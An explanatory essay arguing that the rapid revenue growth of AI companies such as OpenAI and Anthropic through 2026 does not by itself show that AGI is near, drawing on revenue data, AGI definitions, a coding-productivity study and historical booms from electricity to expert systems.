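# Why a Real AI Boom Would Not by Itself Validate Short AGI Timelines

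## What are an AI boom and an AGI timeline?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has made building it an explicit goal. An AGI timeline is a prediction of when someone will succeed. Strictly speaking, it is a probability distribution over dates. A forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, 50% by 2035 and 80% by 2060. Someone with "short timelines" puts much of the probability on the next few years.

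Since 2023 the companies that sell AI models have grown about as fast as any companies of their size ever have, and many people take this growth as a sign that AGI is close. They usually draw that inference while arguing about whether AI is a bubble. Believers answer sceptics by pointing to the revenue, then assume it also shows that AGI will arrive within a few years. The revenue does show that AI is a real and valuable industry, but a person can accept that and still think AGI is decades away.

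### The size of the boom

Most revenue figures in circulation are run rates, meaning revenue from a short recent period scaled up to a full year. The simplest run rate is one month's revenue multiplied by 12, as the podcast host Rob Wiblin explains in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival and the maker of the Claude models, annualises usage fees from the latest 28 days and subscription fees from a single month, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic’s potential record IPO draws orders for six times the shares available*.

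*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for the research institute Epoch AI, gives the longest series of combined revenue figures for OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had reached a revenue run rate of about $1 billion during 2023. The combined run rate was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. OpenAI accounted for a little over $40 billion of the August total, up from $13 billion a year earlier. Adding the two companies' figures is slightly inaccurate because Anthropic counts the full price of what it sells through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its share.

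Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and its prospectus is a firmer source than press reports. It gives the revenue the company actually booked, which is well below the run rate because the business is growing so fast.

| Period | Anthropic's booked revenue | Run rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | |
| 2024 | $386 million | about $1 billion (end of year) |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | about $9 billion (end of year) |
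| January–June 2026 | $16.3 billion | $47 billion (May) |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $71 billion (end of September) |

Boursorama's *Introduction en bourse d'Anthropic* gives the annual and half-year revenue figures, and Fortune (2026) gives the May run rate. By the end of October, the run rate had reached $81 billion, up $10 billion in a month.

Anthropic's growth did slow over the summer. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, after rising about 144% the quarter before. If revenue kept growing 47% a quarter, it would still more than quadruple in a year.

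The number of customers who had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months also grew, from a little more than 1,500 at the end of 2025 to 11,900 on 30 September, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports that these customers included more than half of the Fortune 500. Revenue is fairly concentrated, with five customers accounting for about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026).

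All this is still small compared with the world economy. The research firm Exponential View, cited by You and Bye, estimates that the generative AI industry had a run rate of around $175 billion in June 2026. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* quotes a World Bank figure of $118 trillion for world output last year, so the industry's sales equal about 0.15% of world output.

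### What the revenue settles

"AI is a bubble" can mean that the products are useless and the demand is fake, or that the products are fine but investors have paid too much for the companies. Revenue is good evidence against the first claim, which Wiblin calls "effectively a dead argument" because it is hard to persuade people to spend tens of billions of dollars on something they find useless. He also doesn't think the companies are attracting customers by selling at a loss. He puts Anthropic's gross margin on running its models at over 70% in May 2026, up from 38% a year earlier, though he grants that people dispute which costs to include.

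Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Nolan reports that the company blamed the loss mainly on the price of computing power bought at short notice, along with $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations. This is still a substantive boom, meaning one that rests on products customers use and pay for, not on valuations alone.

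A company with thousands of satisfied customers can still be a terrible investment if its shares are priced too high, so the revenue does not settle whether investors have overpaid. In mid-August, shareholders were talking of a $2 trillion valuation for Anthropic, but expectations fell to around $1.3 trillion after the slower third quarter, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. The shares then sold at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion, counting stock options and the like. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Hürriyet Daily News also reports the International Monetary Fund's worry that if AI earns less than expected, share prices, debts and promised revenue could all lose value together, because the AI companies, their suppliers and their shareholders are so often the same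 firms.

So the revenue refutes one version of the bubble claim but not the other, and it settles even less about AGI. You and Bye write that if models stopped improving tomorrow, revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while, because existing capabilities would still be spreading to new firms and households, a process economists call diffusion. They think that if combined revenue passed $300 billion a year and all progress then stopped in August 2027, AI would still end up as a trillion-dollar industry. An enormous AI boom without AGI is therefore plausible.

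Wiblin thinks AI investment could also pay off without superintelligence. He estimates that the roughly $600 billion the industry is spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 has to bring in about $600 billion a year to earn a good return, since chips wear out. That is far more than AI earns today, but he thinks a couple more years of current trends might be enough.

The two claims are connected in one way, because part of the valuation of AI companies may rest on promises of AGI. If so, a failure to deliver could burst the bubble, as AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* suggests. A high share price would then be evidence of what investors believe about AGI, not evidence about AGI itself. AGI could also arrive on schedule and shareholders could still lose their money, if competition between similar models drives prices down far enough. Anthropic itself warns that advanced models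 may become harder to tell apart, and Hürriyet Daily News cites an Epoch AI estimate that openly downloadable models trail closed ones by only about four months.

### What counts as AGI

Whether AGI is a few years away depends a good deal on how AGI is defined. In 2018, OpenAI defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The writer Jasmine Sun has compiled more than 20 definitions of AGI and related ideas. *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay prompted by the release of OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, sorts such definitions by whether they describe a system's impact on the world, its internal workings, or its behaviour in controlled tests, and finds fault with all of them.

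OpenAI's definition is based on impact, and the essay objects that it describes the state of the world more than it describes a machine. Medical research, for example, includes running experiments on people, and no sensible society would let an AI system do that on its own authority. So the system could not outperform a medical researcher at the whole job, however clever it was. Definitions based on internal workings, such as whether the system really understands cause and effect or can learn new skills as people do, are hard to apply because nobody can readily observe such things. Test scores are easy to observe, but developers can train for the test. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on "human-machine intelligence parity" that is decided by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, and a system could pass those exams without being much use in an office.

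Some forecasters prefer to ask about transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the economy and society is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. This avoids comparing machines with people. The standard is demanding because the Industrial Revolution was remarkable for how long its growth lasted. Annual growth averaged below 3%, as the same essay points out, but it continued for decades. A few spectacular years for AI companies would not meet that standard. AGI might also take a long time to become transformative if firms were slow to reorganise around it.

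These choices move forecasts by years, sometimes by much more. When o3 came out, the economist Tyler Cowen said that it was AGI, so by his usage AGI arrived in 2025. Someone who takes OpenAI's 2018 wording literally could agree with him entirely about what o3 can do and still say that AGI won't arrive until AI has spread through the economy, which AI as Normal Technology predicts will take decades.

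A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues shows the same effect. The researchers gave an even chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave an even chance by 2116. The two answers are 69 years apart, although they ought to be close together because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

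More recent predictions vary just as widely and also concern different things. By 2025 leaders of AI companies were promising AGI within a few years. In October of that year the programmer Andrej Karpathy said that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, would need another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying the new coding agents, he called them a "powerful alien tool". The essay from AI as Normal Technology forecasts economic effects over decades and does not treat AGI as an event with a date. Newer evidence includes a November 2026 estimate by the nonprofit METR, reported by KSL, that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

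### Definitions written in money

A few definitions of AGI are based on an amount of money rather than on what the AI can do. The best known comes from an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI. The Information reported in December 2024 that the agreement treated AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profit. A profit threshold suits a contract because profit is far easier to establish in a legal dispute than intelligence.

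Defining AGI as a level of profit also makes the inference from boom to AGI circular, since rising profits then count as progress towards AGI. But the word loses the meaning that made people care about the date. Microsoft's office software has very probably earned more than $100 billion over its life without being generally intelligent. Conversely, a system that could do any office job might earn its maker relatively little if five competitors sold the same thing.

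The present boom is still well short of even this standard, because the reported threshold is for profit and most of the startling figures are for revenue. At Anthropic's rate of operating profit in its good second quarter, accumulating $100 billion would take more than 25 years.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement so that an independent panel of experts must verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. The companies' announcement gave no profit figure. The panel would face the same disagreement over how to define AGI as everyone else.

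### Measuring capability instead

If money is a poor guide to AI progress, the obvious alternative is to measure what models can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's attempt to do this with a single number per model. It combines results from about 40 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) across many fields. Epoch estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together, so it can compare models even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

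Wiblin says he would choose this indicator of progress if he could look at only one. On his reading, the index rose at a roughly constant pace from 2022 to 2024. It then began to climb two to three times faster when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. He adds that other ways of analyzing the data show a smaller acceleration. No score on the index marks AGI, so its rate of increase doesn't show how far away AGI is.

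Wiblin said in July 2026 that the faster pace of model improvement that began in late 2024 had simply continued. Revenue growth, however, sped up. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 4.7-fold in 2025, and in 2026, up to August, it was growing at a pace equivalent to 7.5-fold a year. One explanation that You and Bye consider is that coding agents crossed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, much as chatbots had with ChatGPT. If that is right, sales can jump when steadily improving models become good enough for a job that many people will pay for, even if the models themselves don't suddenly improve.

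## What do revenue and adoption measure?

An AI company's sales can grow because its models improve, but also because more people hear of the product, or because the company gets more computers to run it on, raises prices, or wins customers from a rival. OpenAI and Anthropic have probably benefited from most of these since 2023, and a revenue figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Why sales grow

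You and Bye divide the growth into progress and diffusion. Diffusion usually follows an S-shaped curve. Sales start slowly, climb steeply as word spreads, and level off once most people who want the product have it. A product that never improves can therefore grow fast for several years. Progress can add revenue for as long as it lasts, but it is hard to tell apart from diffusion because each model improvement may start a new S-curve on top of the old ones.

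OpenAI took in $28 million in 2022 and reached a $1 billion run rate in 2023, after it launched ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth then slowed to about threefold in 2024. According to You and Bye, coding agents may follow the same pattern of a burst and then a slowdown, unless agents become good enough at large projects, or at office work outside programming, to start another burst.

Some of Anthropic's growth also came from catching up with OpenAI. You and Bye therefore add the two companies' revenue together, so that customers switching between them don't count as growth. Little of the combined growth can have come from taking business from smaller model developers, since every other company that only develops models had a revenue run rate below $1 billion.

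Customers can also pay for AI out of their budgets for ordinary software. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. This suggests that the agents are useful, but it also means that some of the AI companies' new revenue used to go to other software companies.

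The two companies also count cloud sales differently. Suppose a customer pays $100 for access to a model through a cloud platform, which keeps $20. Anthropic would book $100 of revenue, and OpenAI would book $80. If the customer switched from OpenAI to Anthropic, the two companies' combined revenue from that sale would rise by 25% even though the customer spent the same amount. Anthropic's method distorts its growth rate only if the share of its sales made through cloud platforms changes.

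### A tenfold rise in revenue

An AI company has to do some computation for everything it sells, so its revenue is the product of four quantities:

revenue = total computation × share of it that serves customers × output per unit of computation × price per unit of output

The rest of the computation goes to research and training new models. Output here means tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

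Suppose a company's revenue grows tenfold in a year while its computing power triples. Revenue per unit of computing power has then grown by a factor of about 3.3, which could happen without the models becoming 3.3 times as valuable. The company might raise the share of its computers that serve customers from 40% to 60%, which multiplies revenue by 1.5. Better software might get 1.5 times as many tokens out of the same chips. The average price per token would then have to rise by only 48%, because 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.48 is about 3.3. Customers might pay that much more because the models had improved, or because computing power was scarce and they had no cheaper alternative.

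The real figures are rougher. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, an August 2026 interview, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel estimates that OpenAI began the year with 2 gigawatts of computing capacity and Anthropic with slightly less, and that each would end it with more than 5. If capacity grew steadily, each company had roughly twice as much by August. OpenAI's revenue run rate also roughly doubled over those months, from about $21 billion to a little over $40 billion, so its revenue per gigawatt hardly changed. Anthropic's run rate rose from about $9 billion to a reported $65 billion by the end of July, so its revenue per gigawatt nearly quadrupled.

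Both companies released better models during that time, so OpenAI's flat revenue per gigawatt doesn't mean its models made no progress. Perhaps Anthropic's models were better suited to the coding work that customers most wanted. A gigawatt is also an imprecise measure of computation. Dylan Patel says the newest chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation.

Margins have changed too. He estimates that computing costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and says Anthropic's revenue has reached as much as $50 million per megawatt, whereas OpenAI once lost money on every use of GPT-4. These are an analyst's estimates, but they suggest that a good part of the recent growth came from earning more on each machine, though not necessarily from charging more per token. Michael Chui of McKinsey says in Tinkoff and colleagues' report that the cost of a token has fallen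 while the number of tokens customers use has risen even faster.

### From a new model to a changed economy

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, splits the path from a new model to a changed economy into four stages. The examples, measures and obstacles below come from Narayanan's slides in that work.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
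|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a tool helps its users | Turning a capable model into a reliable product |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use the tools, safety |
| Adaptation | Software made to order for each user | Economic indicators | Reorganising firms, changing laws and norms |

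A model that passes the bar exam has done well at the invention stage. But lawyers do more than answer exam questions, and a legal assistant that sometimes makes up cases is not yet a good product. Once a decent product exists, early users have to work out what it is for and how to guard against its mistakes. Adaptation takes longest because whole industries have to change. Narayanan gave an example in a conversation with O'Reilly, the technology publisher. If AI could write a large business system from a prompt, developers would make one for each client, or even each team, instead of selling thousands of companies the same system and forcing them to adjust their work to it. He expects that change to take decades, however fast the models improve.

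Revenue mostly tracks the middle of this path. A company that buys ten thousand subscriptions adds to Anthropic's revenue the same month, whether or not it reorganises its work. User counts are an even weaker measure, because someone who uses a chatbot once a week counts as much as someone who uses it all day. Narayanan cites an early estimate that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

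Because of these delays, revenue could keep rising in You and Bye's thought experiment, in which progress halts in August 2027. To reach a trillion dollars a year, the industry's revenue would have to double or triple after the halt, depending on OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of it at the time. Someone who watched only revenue would see a boom much like the previous year's, and might not notice the halt for a year or more.

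The delay can also hide progress. Reasoning models were a large improvement over earlier models, and they had been on sale for about a year when Narayanan spoke to O'Reilly. Yet Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users were using one on a given day. Narayanan attributes the low usage to the time people need to learn new skills and change how they work.

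### Narrow products and unreleased models

Revenue can be high when AI is far from general. Companies would pay a lot for a system that wrote excellent software, even if it could do nothing else and was no closer to running a hospital or a law firm. Today's models are much broader than that, but if You and Bye are right about coding agents, a single kind of work accounts for much of the jump in revenue in 2026. That revenue measures how much programmers' employers value the help, not how many other jobs the same models could do.

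Powerful AI can also earn nothing if its maker keeps it for internal use or holds it back because it is dangerous. When Dylan Patel gave his interview, OpenAI had not yet released its Astra model, and he said Anthropic was also holding back its best model. He argues that such delays can make revenue per megawatt stall or fall, because rivals catch up with the models on sale while the better ones remain unreleased. The leading developer's business would then get worse even as its AI improved.

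Even a released model may earn much less than it is worth to its users. Dylan Patel thinks users have so far kept most of the value. For example, he says that the trading firm Jane Street makes far more from the tokens it buys than Anthropic makes in profit, and that Meta can use the models to improve its advertising algorithms.

### More code but few more releases

AI companies charge for many uses by the token, so they get paid when a model writes code, whether or not the customer ships a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how large the gap between code written and products shipped can be. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the website where most programmers store and share code, and combined its public records with Microsoft's private data on who used which AI tools.

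The economists compared each developer who adopted a tool with a developer from the same calendar week one year earlier who had been similarly active over the previous 12 weeks. Going back a year matters because many apparent non-users in the week of adoption would have been using AI privately. The economists then looked at what happened 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, interactive agents write and edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents complete tasks on their own. The table shows the extra activity Demirer and colleagues attribute to each generation. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request is a proposal to add changes to a project, and a release is a version of the software packaged for users.

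| Activity | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | 1.3 times |

Developers with all three kinds of tool changed 17 times as much code and released 30% more software. Line counts exaggerate the contrast because agents write long-winded code, but releases also increased less than commits did, and that comparison doesn't depend on code length. The 30% may be somewhat low, since autonomous agents cannot publish releases themselves and the economists did not estimate their effect on releases. The result also varied a lot by tool. Developers who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding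 agent, published 29% more releases, while users of the interactive agents from GitHub and OpenAI showed no clear increase.

Demirer and colleagues blame bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code, decide whether it belongs in the product and prepare the release, and more code doesn't make that person much faster. In their model, each stage's output depends on the previous stage's output and on human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. A value above 1 means plentiful code can largely make up for scarce human effort, while a value near 0 means the two are needed in nearly fixed proportions.

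Their estimate is 0.25. They also estimate that a 1% increase in what one stage produces raises the next stage's output by about 0.75%, at least for small changes. If the amount coming out of a stage is multiplied by A and human effort stays the same, these two estimates imply that the next stage's output is multiplied by

(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

As A grows without limit, the first term approaches zero and the result approaches 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59. Even an infinite supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only about 59%.

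That ceiling applies only to tools that only write code. Demirer and colleagues fitted the model to autocomplete. It predicts much smaller gains in files, commits and pull requests than interactive agents produced, because agents also help with the later stages. The bottleneck moves as the tools improve, and the economists think the gap between writing code and shipping it may narrow.

One risk of their method is that people may adopt a tool just when they are about to work hard anyway. To check, the economists ran the same analysis on a paid GitHub subscription with no AI features and found no lasting effect. Docker, a tool for packaging software, had an effect of about 23% on commits, well below the 109% for interactive agents. A bigger limitation is that the data cover only public projects, so they leave out most of the software that companies write for their own use. If firms are spending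 heavily on AI to build such software, the study would miss the result.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four places where people get software: the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores, less on Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not go up in any of the four. The extra apps may not be very good, or people may not have found them yet.

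Demirer and colleagues found that the benefits of interactive agents grew around the launches of stronger models, which suggests that better models raised demand. But token sales rise immediately with the amount of code written, which has grown much more than the amount of finished software.

### Do customers make more money?

Anthropic's revenue is a cost to its customers, which raises the question of whether they profit. Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed 1,719 people between 4 May and 8 June 2026. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that the respondents came from 97 countries.

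The share of organisations using AI agents at scale in at least one part of the business rose from 27% to 40% in a year among those with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, but stayed at 22% among smaller ones. The share of all respondents who said AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit also barely changed, at 37%. Yet 80% said AI had made them personally more productive.

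The profit question is crude because it counts any contribution, so a company whose gain went from tiny to huge would give the same answer both years. Tinkoff and colleagues also report a stricter measure. About 6% of respondents credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and called its impact significant, and that share hadn't grown either. The answers are also respondents' own impressions. Few companies can work out exactly how much of their profit came from AI, and people's opinions of their own productivity are not very reliable.

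The survey shows that adoption and spending can climb for a year without more companies reporting a profit from them. AI could still be useful despite the flat profits. Companies pay for subscriptions and training immediately, and the savings may come later, when they have rearranged the work. Competition may also force a company to pass its savings on to customers.

### Would AGI already be earning trillions?

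In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that AI earns so little outside coding because models lack the necessary abilities, and that people who blame slow diffusion are making excuses for them.

He compares AGI to an employee who could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes and pick up whatever the company's other AI workers had learned. Hiring a person is a gamble because it is hard to tell who is good, but a company could copy an AI that already worked well. Since companies hire people all the time despite that risk, they should find it much easier to take on AGI. He also quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants manage to join a new economy right away. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he concludes that AI can't do their jobs, because companies would otherwise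 be spending trillions on it.

Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI models still lack the ability to learn on the job. He describes a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or just looks like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel agrees, but says the biologist is valuable because she can do hundreds of such tasks without anyone building a new training programme for each one.

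He argues directly against Narayanan and Kapoor, who think even AGI would spread slowly. I find their disagreement easiest to see in radiology.

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, yet forecasters expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan says nobody has identified an ability that explains why radiologists are still needed, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. Dwarkesh Patel could reply that the missing ability is the everyday learning that tests don't measure. The comparison with immigrants is weaker because laws and workplaces already suit human workers. For example, an immigrant doctor can hold a licence and take responsibility for a mistake.

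He also overstated how far the AI companies' revenue fell short, writing that it was four orders of magnitude (10,000 times) too low. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of about $30 billion at the time, and 10,000 times that is $300 trillion, more than twice the world's annual output. The gap between $30 billion and tens of trillions is closer to a factor of 1,000, and by August 2026 it had shrunk to a few hundred.

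A shortage of computers would also limit the sales of a real AGI. Dwarkesh Patel guessed in his conversation with Dylan Patel that a gigawatt might support about a million AI office workers, who would bring in $100 billion a year at $100,000 each. OpenAI and Anthropic had a little under 4 gigawatts between them at the start of 2026. By that guess, they would have earned at most about $400 billion a year if they had used all of it to rent out AGI at human wages. Their actual revenue was less than a tenth of that. This shortfall still counts against the idea that they had AGI, but one much smaller than 10,000-fold is enough to do so. Dwarkesh Patel's guess is very rough, and he thinks full AGI might earn several times more per gigawatt.

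Low revenue is better evidence that AGI hasn't arrived than that it is far off. Dwarkesh Patel notes that the best people in a field often produce a disproportionate share of its value, so revenue could stay low while models match average workers, then rise suddenly once they match the best. He expects AGI within a decade or two.

The argument doesn't work in reverse. Measles causes a fever, so a child without a fever probably doesn't have measles, but most children with a fever have something else. Similarly, AGI might bring in enormous revenue, but less capable AI might too. Dwarkesh Patel expects AI models to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without automating all knowledge work. When he spoke to Dylan Patel, the two leading companies had passed $100 billion a year in revenue, and Dwarkesh still thought their models were far from able to do a whole white-collar job.

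He also describes how revenue could keep growing without general intelligence. AI companies pay suppliers to build practice environments where models learn skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Each new skill gives customers another reason to pay. But he takes this training as a sign that AGI is not imminent, because a system that learned as people do would learn to use the software on the job.

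This explanation would become less convincing if revenue grew large enough. A company could hardly earn close to the total wages of the world's knowledge workers unless its AI did a large part of their work. The combined run rate of $105 billion in August 2026 was at most about 1% of that total.

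## What followed earlier technology booms?

The internet and smartphones made a few companies very rich but did not lead to AGI. People who doubt short timelines often put AI in the same category, as a real and valuable technology that is nonetheless incremental, meaning that it doesn't permanently make the economy grow faster.

Suppose output per hour normally grows 2% a year, and a new technology makes everyone 10% more productive over a decade. Growth rises to about 3% for those ten years and then falls back to 2%, though workers keep the extra 10%. If growth had stayed at 3% instead, workers would be producing 63% more after 50 years than at 2%.

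The Industrial Revolution changed the economic growth rate. *AI as Normal Technology* claims that the internet did not, and that it barely affected GDP.

### The internet and smartphones

The internet and smartphones both spread quickly. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of American adults who were online rose from 14% in 1995 to 52% in 2000, and the share with a smartphone rose from 35% in 2011 to 81% in 2019. Sales grew even faster. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group, put US online advertising revenue at $267 million in 1996 and $8.1 billion in 2000, a thirtyfold rise in four years. Apple's annual accounts show similar growth for the iPhone.

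| Technology | Share of US adults using it | Revenue | US growth in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 14% (1995) to 52% (2000) | US online advertising: $0.27 billion (1996) to $8.1 billion (2000) | 3.3% a year, 1996–2004 |
| Smartphones | 35% (2011) to 81% (2019) | iPhone: $25 billion (2010) to $142 billion (2019) | 1.1% a year, 2010–2019 |

The productivity figures come from the economists Gordon and Sayed (2024), who compare them with average growth of 2.4% a year from 1950 to 2009. Productivity growth was unusually strong in the internet's first decade as a mass technology, but the smartphone's first decade was the worst on record.

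The claim that the internet barely affected GDP is too strong if it covers the computers and software that firms bought to use it. Eight years of growth at 3.3% instead of 2.4% left output per hour about 7% higher, because (1.033 / 1.024)⁸ is about 1.07. Nobody can say exactly how much of that was due to the internet. Annual growth in output per hour was about 1.6 percentage points higher from 1997 to 2005 than from 1981 to 1997. More equipment per worker explains roughly 0.6 of a point. Most of the rest is what economists call multifactor productivity, the growth left over after they account for equipment, hours and skills, which includes the effects of both better technology and better management.

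The faster growth didn't last. *The slowdown in productivity growth and policies that can restore it* (2020), a paper from the Hamilton Project, calls it a "brief burst" and puts growth since 2004 at 1.4% a year. Output per hour doubles in about 21 years at 3.3% growth, but takes about 50 years at 1.4%.

Smartphones can't fairly be blamed for the slowdown, since growth had already dropped to about 1% in 2006, the year before Apple released the iPhone. The financial crisis then depressed investment for years, and the 2010s might have been even worse without smartphones. GDP also misses some of what phones do. When a free map on a phone replaces a $200 navigation device, measured output may even fall. Still, a weak recovery and unmeasured benefits would be unlikely to hide a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Both technologies look incremental in the narrow sense.

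Their early sales were also a poor guide to later sales. US online advertising fell by about a quarter between 2000 and 2002, then grew to about $125 billion by 2019. iPhone revenue reached $155 billion in 2015 and was slightly lower in 2019, because most people who wanted an expensive phone already had one.

### Electricity took forty years

Productivity statistics can miss an important technology for a long time. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David replied that people could have said the same about electricity in 1900.

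Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network. Yet David (1990) reports that in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and even in towns only 8% did. Electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, and electrification took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

Factory design caused much of the delay. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts. The belts all ran at the same speed, and owners stacked several floors around the engine to keep them short. An owner who replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and changed nothing else gained only a little.

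The larger gains from electricity came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order the work was done, spread them over a single floor, and stop one without stopping the rest. But this layout usually required a new building, and few owners wanted to tear down a steam-powered factory that still made money.

American manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first electric power stations opened. Thirteen of the 14 major manufacturing groups had faster multifactor productivity growth than in the previous decade.

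If AI is like electricity, its small effect on today's growth statistics is weak evidence of its eventual effect. AI may well spread faster than electricity did, because firms can use it on computers they already own, but they still have to reorganise their work, which is the slowest stage in Narayanan's account of diffusion.

Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology because almost every industry can use it. AGI would be general in a different sense. An electric motor can run a loom, a lathe or a lift, but a person has to design each machine and decide what it is for. AI could likewise be a general-purpose technology, earning money in every industry while people still did the parts of each job that it couldn't. Widespread sales therefore wouldn't show that AI was generally intelligent.

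### A computer program that saved $40 million a year

AI has had profitable periods before. Expert systems were its commercial success of the 1980s. These programs applied hundreds or thousands of "if this, then that" rules, which programmers wrote after questioning human specialists.

The best-known was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began developing in 1978 for Digital Equipment Corporation, a large computer maker. Digital's customers could choose from many processors, disks, cables and cabinets, and salespeople often forgot a part or ordered two that didn't work together. XCON checked each order, added whatever was missing and worked out where everything should go. For example, one rule might add a controller to any order that had a disk drive but no controller.

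In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig estimate that the program saved Digital about $40 million a year by 1986. Other estimates are closer to $25 million. Even the higher figure was only about 0.5% of Digital's revenue that year, which was about $7.6 billion, but it was a lot of money for one program to save. Russell and Norvig say the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

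None of this brought general intelligence noticeably closer. XCON's knowledge of Digital's cabinets was useless for diagnosing an infection, or even for configuring another company's computers. By 1987 XCON had more than 6,000 rules, and about half of them changed every year as Digital's products changed. Building an expert system for another job meant interviewing different specialists and writing new rules.

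The market for the specialised computers that ran many expert systems collapsed in 1987, and many AI companies failed over the next few years. Today's models come mainly from a different line of research, neural networks that learn from data, so an investor in 1985 who took revenue from expert systems as a sign of progress towards AGI would have been tracking the wrong technology.

The boom in expert systems such as XCON shows that an AI industry can grow a thousandfold in eight years, on products that save customers money, while AGI remains decades away. Claude and ChatGPT are far more general than XCON was, so its decline doesn't show that they will decline too.

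### Hundreds of billions from predicting clicks

Expert systems were a small business by today's standards, but online advertising built on machine learning was a large one. Google's advertising revenue rose from $28 billion in 2010 to $135 billion in 2019, and Facebook's from about $2 billion to $70 billion. Their combined advertising revenue in 2019, a little over $204 billion, was almost twice the run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026.

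An advertising system has to choose which advertisement to show. If advertisers pay only when someone clicks, the revenue it can expect from showing an advertisement once is

expected revenue = price per click × probability of a click

Suppose a car dealer offers $2 per click on its ad and a shoe shop offers 50 cents. If the system predicts that 1% of people will click on the car ad and 6% on the shoe ad, the car ad is worth 2 cents each time it appears and the shoe ad is worth 3 cents. The system should show the shoe ad, even though the dealer offers four times as much per click. More accurate predictions therefore bring in more money, and machine learning is very good at making them.

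Recommendation systems work similarly, but predict what someone will want to watch or buy. Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt of Netflix estimated in 2015 that personalisation and recommendations saved the company more than $1 billion a year, largely because fewer subscribers cancelled. Recommendations influenced about 80% of the hours people watched.

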